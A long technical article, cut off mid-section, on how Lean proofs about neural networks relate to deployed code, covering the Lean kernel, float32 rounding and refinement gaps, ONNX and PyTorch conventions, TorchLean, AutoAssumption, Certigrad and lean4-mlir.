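# From Lean proofs to running machine-learning systems: refinement, rounding error and what proof counts show

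## What a Lean proof says and what a deployed model is

Lean is a proof assistant and a programming language. People use it to write mathematical definitions, state theorems about them, and write proofs whose every step a computer checks. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. The current version, Lean 4, reimplements Lean in Lean itself. De Moura and Ullrich presented it as both a theorem prover and an efficient programming language.

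Researchers now use Lean to prove properties of neural networks, for example that no small change to an image can alter the label a classifier gives it. Such a proof is about a mathematical function, usually over the real numbers. A company, however, deploys a file of trained weights and a program. A compiler turns the program into machine instructions, which a processor executes using numbers of limited precision. Showing that a theorem about the function also holds for the program is a separate task, and it is the more difficult one.

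### Theorems, proofs and the Lean kernel

A Lean file consists mostly of definitions and theorems. Here is one of each:

```lean
def relu (x : Int) : Int := max x 0

theorem relu_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ relu x := by
  unfold relu
  omega
```

The first line defines ReLU for integers. ReLU is an operation in many neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem's statement is the part between its name and `:=`, and it covers every integer x, which testing could not do. The rest is the proof, which uses the tactics `unfold` and `omega`. Tactics are programs that search for a proof.

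Nobody needs to trust Lean's tactics, because a tactic has to produce a proof term, a complete proof in Lean's small core language, and a separate program, the Lean kernel, checks that the term proves the statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate, because the checker can be small and simple no matter how the proof was found. They put the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, which is short enough for other people to write their own. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a kernel written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel.

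The Lean kernel can contain mistakes. Version 4.33.0, released in August 2026, fixed several soundness bugs, which can let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), some could be exploited only by a malicious program inside the same Lean process, but others also got past comparator, the official tool for re-checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an independent checker. For an honest proof about a neural network, this risk is probably small compared with those in the later steps from proof to deployed model.

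A file can also compile with proofs missing. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning and treats it internally as an appeal to an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything at all follows. A theorem that merely uses an unfinished lemma from elsewhere still gets the double check mark that Lean's editor shows beside proved theorems, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. The command `#print axioms` exposes such cases by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof the list should contain at most three names, whose formal statements stand in Lean's *Axioms* chapter:

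- `propext`, or (a ↔ b) → a = b. Two propositions that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`, or Nonempty α → α. Given a proof that a type α has at least one element, the axiom supplies an element, with no indication of which. Ordinary classical reasoning in Lean, including "P or not P", rests on it.
- `Quot.sound`, or r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b. If a relation r links a and b, they become equal in the quotient, the type that results from merging linked elements. Mathlib builds the real numbers with it.

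A fourth name, `Lean.trustCompiler`, appears when a proof relies on the result of running compiled code. Freer and Subramanian say that running compiled code can be 10,000 times faster than computing inside the Lean kernel but requires trusting the whole compiler.

A clean list shows that the theorem has a valid proof, but only a person can judge whether the statement means what its reader takes it to mean. Mathlib, for instance, defines the derivative of a function to be 0 wherever the function is not differentiable. ReLU has a kink at 0 and therefore no derivative there, so a theorem about "the derivative of ReLU at 0" can be correct and still mislead.

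### Running Lean code

Lean can check `relu_nonneg` without running `relu`. To run `relu` as a compiled program, Lean translates the definition into C, and a C compiler turns that into machine instructions. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's compiler receives a recursive function with its recursion intact, while the Lean kernel receives a translation into more primitive constructions. A programmer may also attach a faster replacement, written in C for example, to a definition. The compiled program then runs the replacement, even though the theorem is about the original definition.

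*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, gives two lists of what a user has to trust. The list for a proof includes Lean's logic, the checker, and the underlying hardware and operating system. For a compiled program, the user must also trust every replacement, the Lean compiler and the C compiler. A running system's trusted computing base is everything that must be assumed correct for a guarantee about the system to hold.

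Proofs and running programs differ most in how they represent numbers. A real number in Mathlib is an equivalence class of infinite sequences of fractions, and no program can decide in general which of two real numbers is larger. Lean therefore cannot compile a classifier that picks the highest of ten real-valued scores. Programs use floating-point numbers instead. Until recently, Lean's floating-point types had no logical content, so nobody could prove even that a < b and b < c together give a < c, as Rute, Himmel and Roux (2025) discussed on Lean's online forum.

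Lean 4.33.0 changed this by giving the floating-point types a logical model, so users can now prove, for instance, that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3. According to the Lean Language Reference, compiled programs still do their arithmetic in native code. Lean's developers tested the model against that code on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a public test suite, but did not prove that the two agree.

Roux mentioned a workaround from before the model existed, which was to write the code once for any type of number, prove theorems about the real-number version, and run the floating-point version. He added that this proves nothing about the floating-point version's rounding errors. People still find the scheme attractive because both versions come from the same source code and look like the same function.

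### From formula to hardware

Take a small classifier for handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 8 × 8 pixels, so 64 brightness values x₁ to x₆₄ between 0 and 1, and it computes one score for each digit i:

sᵢ(x) = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢ,₆₄x₆₄

The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score. In Lean, it is a function over the real numbers, with the trained weights W as constants. Every finite floating-point weight is exactly equal to a fraction, so a Lean file can contain the weights without loss. A proof that uses weights rounded to four decimal places is about a slightly different classifier.

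In Python the model is one line of PyTorch, the usual library for training networks, surrounded by code that loads and prepares the images. That surrounding code often causes errors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining, running and verifying networks in Lean, and cites empirical studies of deep-learning bugs in which many failures are mismatches of tensor shape, number format, memory layout or preprocessing. If the training script reads the image row by row and the production script reads it column by column, both pass 64 numbers to the model and no error message appears, but the scores are wrong. Pixel scaling also affects rounding. A brightness of 5/16 has an exact binary representation but 5/255 does not, so scaling by 255 introduces rounding error before the first multiplication.

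To run the model outside Python, engineers usually export it to a format such as ONNX, which stores a model as a computation graph, a list of operations and the tensors (arrays of numbers) that pass between them. One export method, tracing, runs the program once on an example input and records the operations it executes. George and colleagues note that a trace can miss control flow. If the Python code has a branch that rejects blank images and the example image is not blank, the exported graph will not contain that branch. Each graph must also declare which of ONNX's numbered operator sets it uses, so its meaning depends on that version and on the software that reads it.

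A compiler then turns the graph into a program for a particular machine. It may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, or split a long sum into blocks. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book which takes its examples from Lean proofs to code running on graphics cards, has to state its error bounds for every order of summation, because the compiler it uses, IREE, reorders sums freely.

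The compiled program calls GPU kernels, which are routines that run on a graphics processor and are unrelated to the Lean kernel. A vendor library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS may choose among several implementations of the same matrix product. According to George and colleagues, some parallel sums add their terms in an order that is not fixed, so two runs on one machine can differ. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic also leaves some choices to hardware designers and language implementers. According to the Lean Language Reference, a different C compiler, library version or compilation flag can change a result. Some systems also replace extremely small numbers with zero for speed.

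### Float32 and the order of a sum

Several of these steps change only the order in which a program adds numbers. This would not affect the result over the real numbers, but it can in float32, the 32-bit IEEE 754 format common in machine learning.

A float32 number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. An implicit leading 1 brings the precision to 24 significant bits, as TorchLean's documentation sets out. Every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, therefore fits exactly. Just above that the format contains only every second whole number. 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two neighbours, and the standard's default rule for ties picks 2^24. Adding another 1 gives 2^24 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2^24 + 2 does fit:

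(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24

2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2

The law (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) is a theorem about real numbers in Lean, but this pair of sums shows that it fails for float32. Even `relu_nonneg` needs an extra hypothesis for float32, that the input is not NaN, a marker for undefined results. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when its input is NaN, and the comparison 0 ≤ NaN is false.

The digit classifier never gets near 2^24 if its weights have size at most 1, because 64 products of size at most 1 add up to at most 64. But the same effect occurs on a much smaller scale whenever an exact sum needs more than 24 bits and the processor has to round it, because the order of addition determines which partial sums get rounded. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* reports the size of this effect for two networks, each trained through two independent compilers from the same starting weights and data.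 For a plain network on handwritten digits, the losses, which measure how wrong the predictions are, agreed to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ after one training step. For a convolutional network with batch normalization, which averages over roughly 100,000 numbers, they agreed only to about 10⁻⁴. The book attributes the looser agreement to the different orders of summation, not to a mistake in either compiler.

### Exact and approximate refinement

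Write *spec* for the specification, the mathematical function that a program should compute, and *impl* for the function that the running program does compute. The program refines the specification exactly if

impl(x) = spec(x) for every admissible input x.

A refinement claim includes the set of inputs it covers. For the classifier, these might be all images of 64 float32 values between 0 and 1, with NaN excluded. If impl exactly refines spec on those inputs, every theorem about spec's outputs on them also holds for impl. George and colleagues prove a small result of this kind in TorchLean. They model float32 arithmetic in two ways, bit by bit and as exact arithmetic followed by rounding, and show that both models give the same number for the basic operations as long as nothing overflows and no infinity or NaN occurs.

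Between a function over the reals and its float32 version, equality is usually too much to ask. Approximate refinement asks for less:

|impl(x) − spec(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a stated domain D.

For a classifier, the inequality has to hold for each score. A lower bound proved for spec(x) also weakens by ε when applied to impl(x). If spec(x) is at least 0.5 and ε is 0.1, then impl(x) is at least 0.4. If the proof shows only that spec(x) is positive, the same ε leaves the sign of impl(x) undetermined. The domain matters as much as the error, since a bound proved for brightness values between 0 and 1 does not cover a service that feeds in values up to 255.

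Both forms can be chained. Equalities combine into an equality, and errors add up: if a compiled program stays within ε₁ of the ONNX graph, and the graph within ε₂ of the formula, then on inputs that both bounds cover the program stays within ε₁ + ε₂ of the formula. A link for which nobody has proved any relation contributes no finite number to that sum. This is a refinement gap, and a careful proof elsewhere in the chain does not make up for it. For the digit classifier, gaps can open at each of these links:

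| Link | Relation one could aim to prove | How a gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| Real formula to float32 formula | Approximate | Nobody bounds the rounding error |
| Float32 formula to PyTorch program | Exact, if both fix the same order of operations | Pixels arrive in another order or on another scale |
| PyTorch program to ONNX graph | Exact, under the same condition | The trace drops a branch, or an operator has another meaning in another version |
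| ONNX graph to compiled program | Exact if the compiler keeps the order of operations, otherwise approximate | The compiler fuses or reorders without a proved bound |
| Compiled program to the numbers that come out | Exact or approximate, for declared hardware and settings | A GPU kernel adds in an unknown order |

George and colleagues write the last link as a contract. The output of a native routine should approximately equal the float32 meaning of the operation, under explicit conditions on shape, number format, memory layout, rounding mode, order of summation and determinism. Where they have tested this agreement but not proved it, they record it as an assumption, so readers can see what remains unproved.

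### A classifier with 64 inputs

Suppose now that the digit classifier has weights of size at most 1 and no bias, the constant that many models add to each score. Take one test image x⁰ of a 3, and let R be the set of all images with brightness values in [0, 1] in which no pixel differs from x⁰ by more than δ = 0.02. Lean proves, over the real numbers, that the score for 3 beats the score for 8 by a margin m > 0:

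s₃(x) − s₈(x) ≥ m for every x in R.

The argument is short. The difference between the scores is the sum of (W₃ⱼ − W₈ⱼ)xⱼ over the 64 pixels. Moving pixel j by at most δ can lower it by at most δ|W₃ⱼ − W₈ⱼ|. So one may take

m = Σⱼ (W₃ⱼ − W₈ⱼ)x⁰ⱼ − δ Σⱼ |W₃ⱼ − W₈ⱼ|

whenever the right-hand side is positive. No such theorem can hold for all images at once: without a bias, an entirely black image gets the score 0 for every digit, and the margin vanishes. George and colleagues carried out this sort of check on a linear classifier for 8 × 8 digits, also with pixel changes of up to 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and their Lean checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust.

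The deployed classifier computes two other numbers, ŝ₃(x) and ŝ₈(x), which the theorem does not cover. Each is a float32 sum of 64 products, added in whatever order the GPU kernel uses and rounded along the way. Whether ŝ₃(x) > ŝ₈(x) also holds for every float32 image in R depends on how m compares with the possible rounding error in each sum, and the proof over the reals does not bound that error.

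## Stating in Lean what a PyTorch or ONNX model computes

The margin proved for the digit classifier depends on a formula for its scores. Somebody wrote that formula after reading a PyTorch program, or a tool extracted it from an exported file. If the program computes a different function, a bound on rounding error does not help, because it bounds the distance to the wrong value.

A PyTorch program leaves much of what it computes unspecified until it runs. The line `scores = x @ W.T + b` does not specify the shapes or number format of its arrays, and it can do different things on different inputs. A Lean definition has to specify all of this in advance.

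### Conventions that change the function

George and colleagues list mismatches of shape, number format and layout among the common sources of bugs, along with padding, masks and the switch between training and evaluation. With such bugs, the model still runs and exports but computes something other than what was intended.

PyTorch and ONNX treat padding differently when an average-pooling layer reaches the edge of an image, where zeros stand in for missing neighbours. By default, PyTorch includes those zeros in the average and ONNX leaves them out. If the layer averages three values at a time and sees one padding zero and two real values of 3, the result is 2 in PyTorch and 3 in ONNX. An exporter can set the option explicitly, but a person who rewrites the layer from memory may well choose the wrong setting.

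Language models use masks to stop each word from attending to later words, and PyTorch has two conventions for these masks. In its function for scaled dot-product attention, `True` marks a position that the model may attend to, whereas in its multi-head attention module `True` marks a position to ignore. In a two-word text, the correct mask makes the first word attend only to itself. A mask written for the opposite convention makes the first word attend only to the second, which should have been hidden from it.

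The output of batch normalization depends on a mode that the user sets elsewhere in the program. The layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode, PyTorch computes both from the current batch, so a batch with the values 1 and 3 becomes −1 and 1 (ignoring a tiny constant that PyTorch adds to the variance). In evaluation mode, it uses averages from earlier training. If the stored mean is 0 and the stored variance is 1, the values stay at 1 and 3. In training mode, the output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch, so a theorem can't treat it as a function of that image alone.

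### ONNX versions and traces

ONNX removes some of the ambiguity because its specification describes in prose what each operation computes. These descriptions can change between operator sets.

A Lean definition of ONNX softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities, needs to specify the operator set version because the operation changed in version 13. The older version flattened all dimensions from a chosen one onward, by default the second, into a single row and normalized over it. The newer version normalizes along one dimension, by default the last. With default settings and a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros, the older operator returns 1/4 everywhere and the newer one returns 1/2.

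An ONNX working group also aims to define a safety-related profile, with a restricted set of operators and more precise specifications. This would make it easier to check a Lean definition against ONNX, though someone would still have to write the definition and check it.

An unambiguous graph can still compute something different from the original program. For example, tracing can lose loops as well as branches. Suppose a Python function sums the entries of its input in a loop, and an engineer traces it with the input (1, 2, 3). The trace adds the first three entries and contains no loop. Given (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), the Python function returns 15, but the exported graph returns 6, if it accepts the longer input at all. PyTorch's newer exporter, which builds on `torch.export`, stops with an error at most branches that depend on tensor values. This is safer, but the engineer then has to rewrite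 the model.

### Shapes as types

TorchLean starts from the other end. It fixes what a model means inside Lean, and then relates programs to that meaning. It begins with tensors, which George and colleagues define roughly as follows:

```lean
inductive Shape where
  | scalar : Shape
  | dim : Nat → Shape → Shape

inductive Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type where
  | scalar : α → Tensor α .scalar
  | dim : {n : Nat} → {s : Shape} →
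      (Fin n → Tensor α s) → Tensor α (.dim n s)
```

A shape is either a single number or n copies of a smaller shape. The 64 brightness values of a digit image have the shape `dim 64 scalar`, and a 10 × 64 weight matrix has the shape `dim 10 (dim 64 scalar)`. `Fin n` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. A tensor with 64 entries is a function that takes an index in `Fin 64` and returns an entry. The letter α stands for the entries' type, such as real numbers or float32.

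Because the shape is part of the type, Lean rejects a layer with 10 outputs followed by a layer that expects 64 inputs before anything runs. In PyTorch, the same mistake causes an error only when the program runs that line. The check is useful because shape mismatches are a common bug.

An 8 × 8 image and its transpose have the same type, so Lean's type checker cannot detect when a programmer uses one in place of the other. TorchLean's tensor definition also does not specify whether a computer stores an array row by row or column by column. This keeps proofs simple, but any mix-up between the two orders happens in the code that fills the tensor, which the theorem does not cover.

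### Operators and graphs

TorchLean represents a model as a numbered list of nodes. Each node has an operator tag such as `matmul` or `relu`, the numbers of its parents (the nodes whose results it uses) and the shape of its output. A node may only use nodes with smaller numbers, so the graph has no cycles and a single pass through the list computes every node's result.

Each tag τ has a typed signature, which gives the shapes of its k inputs and of its output:

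sig(τ) = (s₁, …, sₖ) → s

For the digit classifier, `matmul` takes a 10 × 64 matrix and a vector of length 64 and returns a vector of length 10. Each tag also has a denotation, written ⟦τ⟧ with the entry type α as a subscript. This is the mathematical function that the tag stands for:

⟦τ⟧_α : Tensor_α(s₁) × … × Tensor_α(sₖ) → Tensor_α(s)

Each operator's tag includes all the settings that affect the function it computes. A convolution's tag includes its padding, and a softmax's tag includes the dimension along which it normalizes. The attention operator takes its mask as an explicit input, and its definition states what the mask does.

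The denotation of a whole graph G, written ⟦G⟧_α, is the function that one obtains by evaluating the nodes in order. The graph does not mention α, so one graph has several readings. The function y = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.25), for example, becomes a graph of six nodes:

| Node | Operation | Parents | Over the reals, x = (1, 0.5) | Over intervals, x₁ in [0.9, 1.1], x₂ in [0.4, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
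| 0 | input x | none | (1, 0.5) | ([0.9, 1.1], [0.4, 0.6]) |
| 1 | constant W | none | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| 2 | constant b | none | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | `matmul` | 1, 0 | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| 4 | `add` | 3, 2 | 0.25 | [−0.25, 0.75] |
| 5 | `relu` | 4 | 0.25 | [0, 0.75] |

The interval reading applies to a whole box of inputs. The value at node 3 is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, because x₂ has a negative weight, so the lower bound is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 0. The last row bounds the output for every x in the box. For a supported set of operators, George and colleagues prove that such intervals contain the true values, first for each operator and then for whole graphs by induction over the nodes.

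The graph also returns 0.25 at x = (1, 0.5) when interpreted over float32, because float32 can represent every intermediate number exactly. At most inputs, the float32 and real-number interpretations give slightly different results.

Using one graph for all three readings prevents anyone from accidentally running a convolution with one padding and verifying it with another, as long as both steps use that graph. Each relation between the readings, such as "the interval contains the real value", still needs its own theorem.

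### From a TorchLean program to its graph

Users of TorchLean write models as programs in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch. TorchLean then lowers such a program, which means that it translates it into a graph. For a program p with trained parameters θ, lowering produces a graph G and a store P_θ that holds the parameters. The intended relation is

eval_src(p, θ, x) = ⟦G⟧_α(P_θ, x) for every input x.

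The left side is the result of running the source program, and the right side is the function the graph denotes. The refinement is exact, with no error term, because both sides use the same type of numbers.

George and colleagues prove the equation for a forward fragment of the language. Programs in this fragment compute outputs but not gradients, and do not take other functions as arguments. The theorem also covers failures, so if a shape does not match, the program and the graph return the same error. The proof goes through the translation one node at a time, showing that each new node uses only earlier nodes, that its shape obeys the operator's signature, and that its value equals that of the source program at the corresponding point.

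No such theorem exists yet for arbitrary TorchLean programs. TorchLean writes a model as a generic function that works with any backend, whether it computes numbers or builds a graph. Proving the equation for all programs would require showing that a generic function cannot behave differently depending on the backend. George and colleagues leave this proof, or a different encoding of programs, to future work.

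A separate theorem covers eager execution, in which TorchLean runs each operation immediately and records it. It gives a graph with the same values and gradients for each run, whereas the lowering theorem gives one graph for all inputs. If a program has a branch for blank images, the graph for one run may include that branch and the graph for the next may not. A property proved for all images from the graph of a single run may therefore not hold for the program, which is also the problem with careless tracing.

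The graph language has no branches or loops that depend on the data. TorchLean writes out a recurrent network's steps for a fixed length. It looks up a table row by multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1, so that (0, 1, 0) selects the second of three rows. More general indexing is outside the verified language. Updates to batch normalization's running averages also happen outside the graph, which keeps the graph a function of its inputs and parameters.

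In all of these theorems, the source program is already written in Lean. A model that begins as an ONNX file must first be translated into Lean, and TorchLean does not prove this translation correct. To take part in a standard set of verification benchmarks, George and colleagues use a Python script that converts the ONNX network and the property to be verified into a JSON file, from which Lean builds its graph. If the script gave softmax the meaning from the wrong operator set, Lean would prove true statements about the wrong graph. The script is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any claim about the ONNX model.

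### A certificate for the wrong function

George and colleagues give a short formula for a broadcasting bug, and it is worth working through with numbers. Broadcasting is the rule by which PyTorch repeats a smaller array to match a larger one. A model that scores a batch of images adds a bias bⱼ to the score for class j:

Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The index i runs over images and j runs over classes. A wrong broadcast adds bᵢ instead of bⱼ, so each image gets its own bias, which is the same for every class.

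Suppose the classifier only distinguishes 3s from 8s, and has learned the bias b = (0, 2). The deployed PyTorch program adds it correctly. To prepare the model for verification, an engineer rebuilds it in a second script and stores the bias as a 2 × 1 column instead of a vector of length 2. PyTorch lines up shapes from the right, so it now repeats the bias across the classes. With a batch of two images, both programs run:

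| Image | Scores before the bias (3, 8) | Deployed program | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a badly written 3 | (3, 2) | (3, 4), answer 8 | (3, 2), answer 3 |
| B, an 8 | (1, 4) | (1, 6), answer 8 | (3, 6), answer 8 |

Suppose that the permitted changes to the pixels can move each score before the bias by at most 0.4. For image A, the rebuilt model then gives the digit 3 a score of at least 2.6 and the digit 8 a score of at most 2.4, so a verifier correctly certifies that the rebuilt model answers 3 for every permitted version of the image. The deployed program gives the digit 3 at most 3.4 and the digit 8 at least 3.6, so it wrongly answers 8 for all of them.

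Every step of the verification was valid. George and colleagues write that such a result "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". A test on image B would not have revealed the problem, because both models give 8. Testing other batch sizes might have revealed it. With three images PyTorch reports an error, and with one image it returns a 2 × 2 array where the caller expects one row.

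In Lean the addition could look like this:

```lean
def addBias {α : Type} [Add α] {B C : Nat}
    (X : Fin B → Fin C → α) (b : Fin C → α) :
    Fin B → Fin C → α :=
  fun i j => X i j + b j
```

If someone writes `b i` in the last line, Lean rejects the definition, because `i` ranges over the B images and `b` expects one of the C classes. George and colleagues use the broadcasting bug to show how types for shapes catch such errors. But if the definition fixes both B and C at 2, `i` and `j` have the same type and Lean accepts `b i`. It is therefore safer to state a model for an arbitrary batch size, even if the deployed system always uses the same one.

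### Ways to obtain the Lean definition

For a model that already exists in another language, there are several ways to arrive at a Lean definition:

| Route | Starting point | Branches and loops | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription by hand | Source code | Kept, if the reader notices them | Each transcription |
| Translation of a captured graph | A recording of the program's operations | Mostly lost or refused | The capture, and one rule per operation |
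| Import of an ONNX file | The exported file | Kept as far as the exporter kept them | The importer and its reading of the operator set, and often the exporter |
| Translation with Aeneas | Rust source code | Kept | The translator, and the definitions of external functions |

Transcription is the most flexible method. A person or a language model reads the code and writes a Lean definition of the same function, which is often short enough for others to review. But transcribing each new model can introduce errors, and nothing checks that the definition still matches the code afterwards. If someone changes the Python program, the theorem about the old version still compiles.

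A program can translate a captured graph into Lean mechanically. PyTorch's `torch.fx`, for instance, represents a model as a list of operations, and the translator can apply a fixed rule to each kind of operation. A wrong rule would affect every model that uses the operation, but I still expect such errors to be easier to find than mistakes in transcribing models by hand, since reviewers need to read each rule only once and can test it on many models. The translator cannot recover what the capture missed, such as an untaken branch, or detect that somebody captured the model in training mode.

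ONNX import adds another conversion, from PyTorch's operations to ONNX's, but it can start from the file that a company deploys. A theorem about that file does not depend on whether the export from PyTorch was faithful, although the file may still not be the model its developers intended. The importer itself can also be formally verified. George and colleagues cite a network converter for Coq, another proof assistant, that Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov verified in 2025.

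Aeneas translates source code written in Rust, including branches and loops, into Lean functions. Rust restricts which part of a program may modify a piece of memory at any moment, which lets Aeneas replace each modification with a function that returns a new value. Aeneas could suit a model whose inference code is in Rust, but any call to an external mathematics library would still need a definition in Lean.

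Python has no comparable rules. One part of a Python program can modify an object that another part is using, or replace a method while the program runs, so a translator would have to be limited to a subset of the language that avoids such changes. It would also need a Lean definition for each PyTorch operator the program uses, since those operators are mostly written in C++ and CUDA. A graph importer needs the same operator definitions, but the translator would also need rules for Python's control flow.

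TorchLean's tool for Python captures a graph instead of translating the source. A programmer puts `@torchlean.compile` above a PyTorch or JAX model. On the first call, the tool captures the computation for the whole batch and checks the graph's structure and types. Later compatible calls reuse that graph. PyTorch or JAX then runs the graph that TorchLean checked. In TorchLean's documentation, George and colleagues state that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. If the capture dropped something the programmer wrote, TorchLean may check the same wrong graph that PyTorch or JAX runs.

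### A checklist for transcription

Transcription becomes more reliable if it follows a fixed procedure. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to write Lean proofs about 89 published algorithms that make language models more efficient to run. Of these, 26 concern speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next few words and a large model accepts or replaces them. For each field, the paper states a contract, the property that every algorithm in that field should have. The contract for speculative decoding describes the distribution of the output and the number of words produced by one pass of the large model.

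The researchers first rewrite each algorithm as a single self-contained Python file. For an algorithm that the field's benchmark already implements, this file must reproduce the benchmark's reported scores. For others, it must reproduce some of the results in the original paper. An agent then turns the file into a proof document under these rules:

- The agent confirms by hash that the code is the version that produced the scores. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone edits the file.
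- The agent writes its definitions from the code, one for each line of logic. It uses the paper only as a guide to which assumptions to state.
- A coverage test checks that the document accounts for every line of logic in the code.

A second agent transcribes the document into Lean, and the proof counts only if Lean accepts it with no step left unproved.

Code is preferred to papers because, according to Sadalski and colleagues, papers often omit assumptions that are in the code, such as when a speculative decoder stops proposing words. Someone writing a Lean definition from the paper would have to guess, and might define an algorithm that nobody ran.

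The procedure produced proofs that eight published decoders are exact, meaning that they preserve the large model's output distribution. For five of the eight, exactness had been claimed but not proved. Sadalski and colleagues also inserted bugs and report that the proof checks caught all of them, while benchmarks caught about half. This is good evidence that proof checks detect errors that benchmarks miss, but the experiment does not measure how often an agent misreads a line of correct code.

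Each rule also leaves something unchecked. The hash identifies the Python file but not the PyTorch version, which determines what the file's operations compute, so it helps that the researchers record software versions with every score. The coverage test checks that each line has a counterpart but doesn't check that the counterpart is correct. If a line averages over images and the agent writes an average over classes, the line still counts as covered, and Lean will catch the mistake only if it breaks the proof.

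A person also has to read the contract, as Sadalski and colleagues acknowledge, because Lean cannot check whether it matches what people in the field mean. A contract that specified the distribution of each individual word, but not how successive words depend on one another, would be too weak, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. The agents also choose how to divide an algorithm into assumptions. A second attempt at the same code could produce a different set that still proves the contract, and the researchers have not measured how much the sets vary between attempts.

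## Generating the running code from the proved definition

When a developer imports or transcribes an existing model into Lean, the user always has to trust the translation. The developer can avoid this by writing the model in Lean from the start and generating the deployed program from it. The theorems and the program then share one definition, and the risk of error moves to the steps that turn it into running code.

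### Certigrad

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, an early system of this kind built in a predecessor of today's Lean. The work targeted the code that computes gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient code is wrong, training may stall, but noisy data or a badly chosen model can also cause this, so programmers may not suspect the code.

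A small example from the paper shows how a proof exposes such an error. The softplus function is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) for its derivative. When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean's simplification leaves the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false for every x except 0. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

Certigrad trains models in which some steps draw random numbers. The loss is then an average over all possible draws, and the program estimates its gradient from a sample. For a graph g with a parameter θ and random values X at its nodes, the main theorem is

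E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here bprop is Certigrad's gradient program, cost is the loss for one set of draws, and E is the average over draws. The theorem means that bprop returns an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Suppose z comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A program can write z as θ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0, and return 2(θ + ε). If θ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it returns 3 instead of 2, but these errors average to zero. The theorem does not limit the error in a single estimate.

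The equation holds only under several conditions, some of which Selsam and colleagues discovered only when a proof failed. For example, each node needs a unique name, certain nodes must be differentiable for all random draws, and the integrals that define the averages must exist. The theorem applies to a particular model only once someone has proved these conditions for it. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that proves them and used it on the model they trained.

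They also had to assume much of the mathematics. Today's Mathlib constructs the real numbers and proves the rules of calculus, but Certigrad took both as axioms. This is risky because one careless axiom can make everything provable. The paper's example is the rule x/x = 1 without the condition x ≠ 0, which leads to

0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

Selsam and colleagues deliberately began with axioms that left out conditions on integrals, and corrected the axioms after finishing the main proof. The correction added two preconditions to the theorem but did not change the program.

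Certigrad's developers then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few random variables and reconstructs the images from them, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as it did for the same model in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. For this run, they replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and the proved tensor operations with Eigen, a C++ library. They acknowledge that using floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification, and that the guarantee depends on Eigen's operations matching the ones in the proof. Nobody proved that Certigrad's procedure for drawing samples from a normal distribution agrees with the formula it is paired with, so the guarantee also depends on that assumption.

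### The lean4-mlir project

Brett Koonce's project lean4-mlir generates code for graphics cards. The project's README, *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026), describes the current version, and his book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* explains the proofs. Both are Koonce's own accounts of his work. Anyone can rebuild the proofs without a graphics card, and the smallest complete example takes about a minute.

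The project's proofs and code generator were at first written independently, according to an earlier edition of *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, for version 0.5.2. The generator was about 5,000 lines long, and the proofs used 30 axioms. In an early draft of *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the derivatives of a dense layer and of ReLU were among the assumptions. Because no proof linked the theorems to the code, a theorem about a gradient could be correct while the generated program computed something else. Koonce has since proved the derivatives from Mathlib's definition, with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and has connected the proofs to the generated code through a shared datatype.

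The earlier README also lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. This does not weaken the proofs, because the Lean kernel checks them regardless of who wrote them.

### Vector-Jacobian products

Take a layer f that turns m numbers into n numbers. Its Jacobian is the table of all partial derivatives ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ, which give the effect of each input on each output. During training, a vector v arrives from the next layer, where vⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output j. The layer has to pass back the derivative of the loss with respect to each of its inputs:

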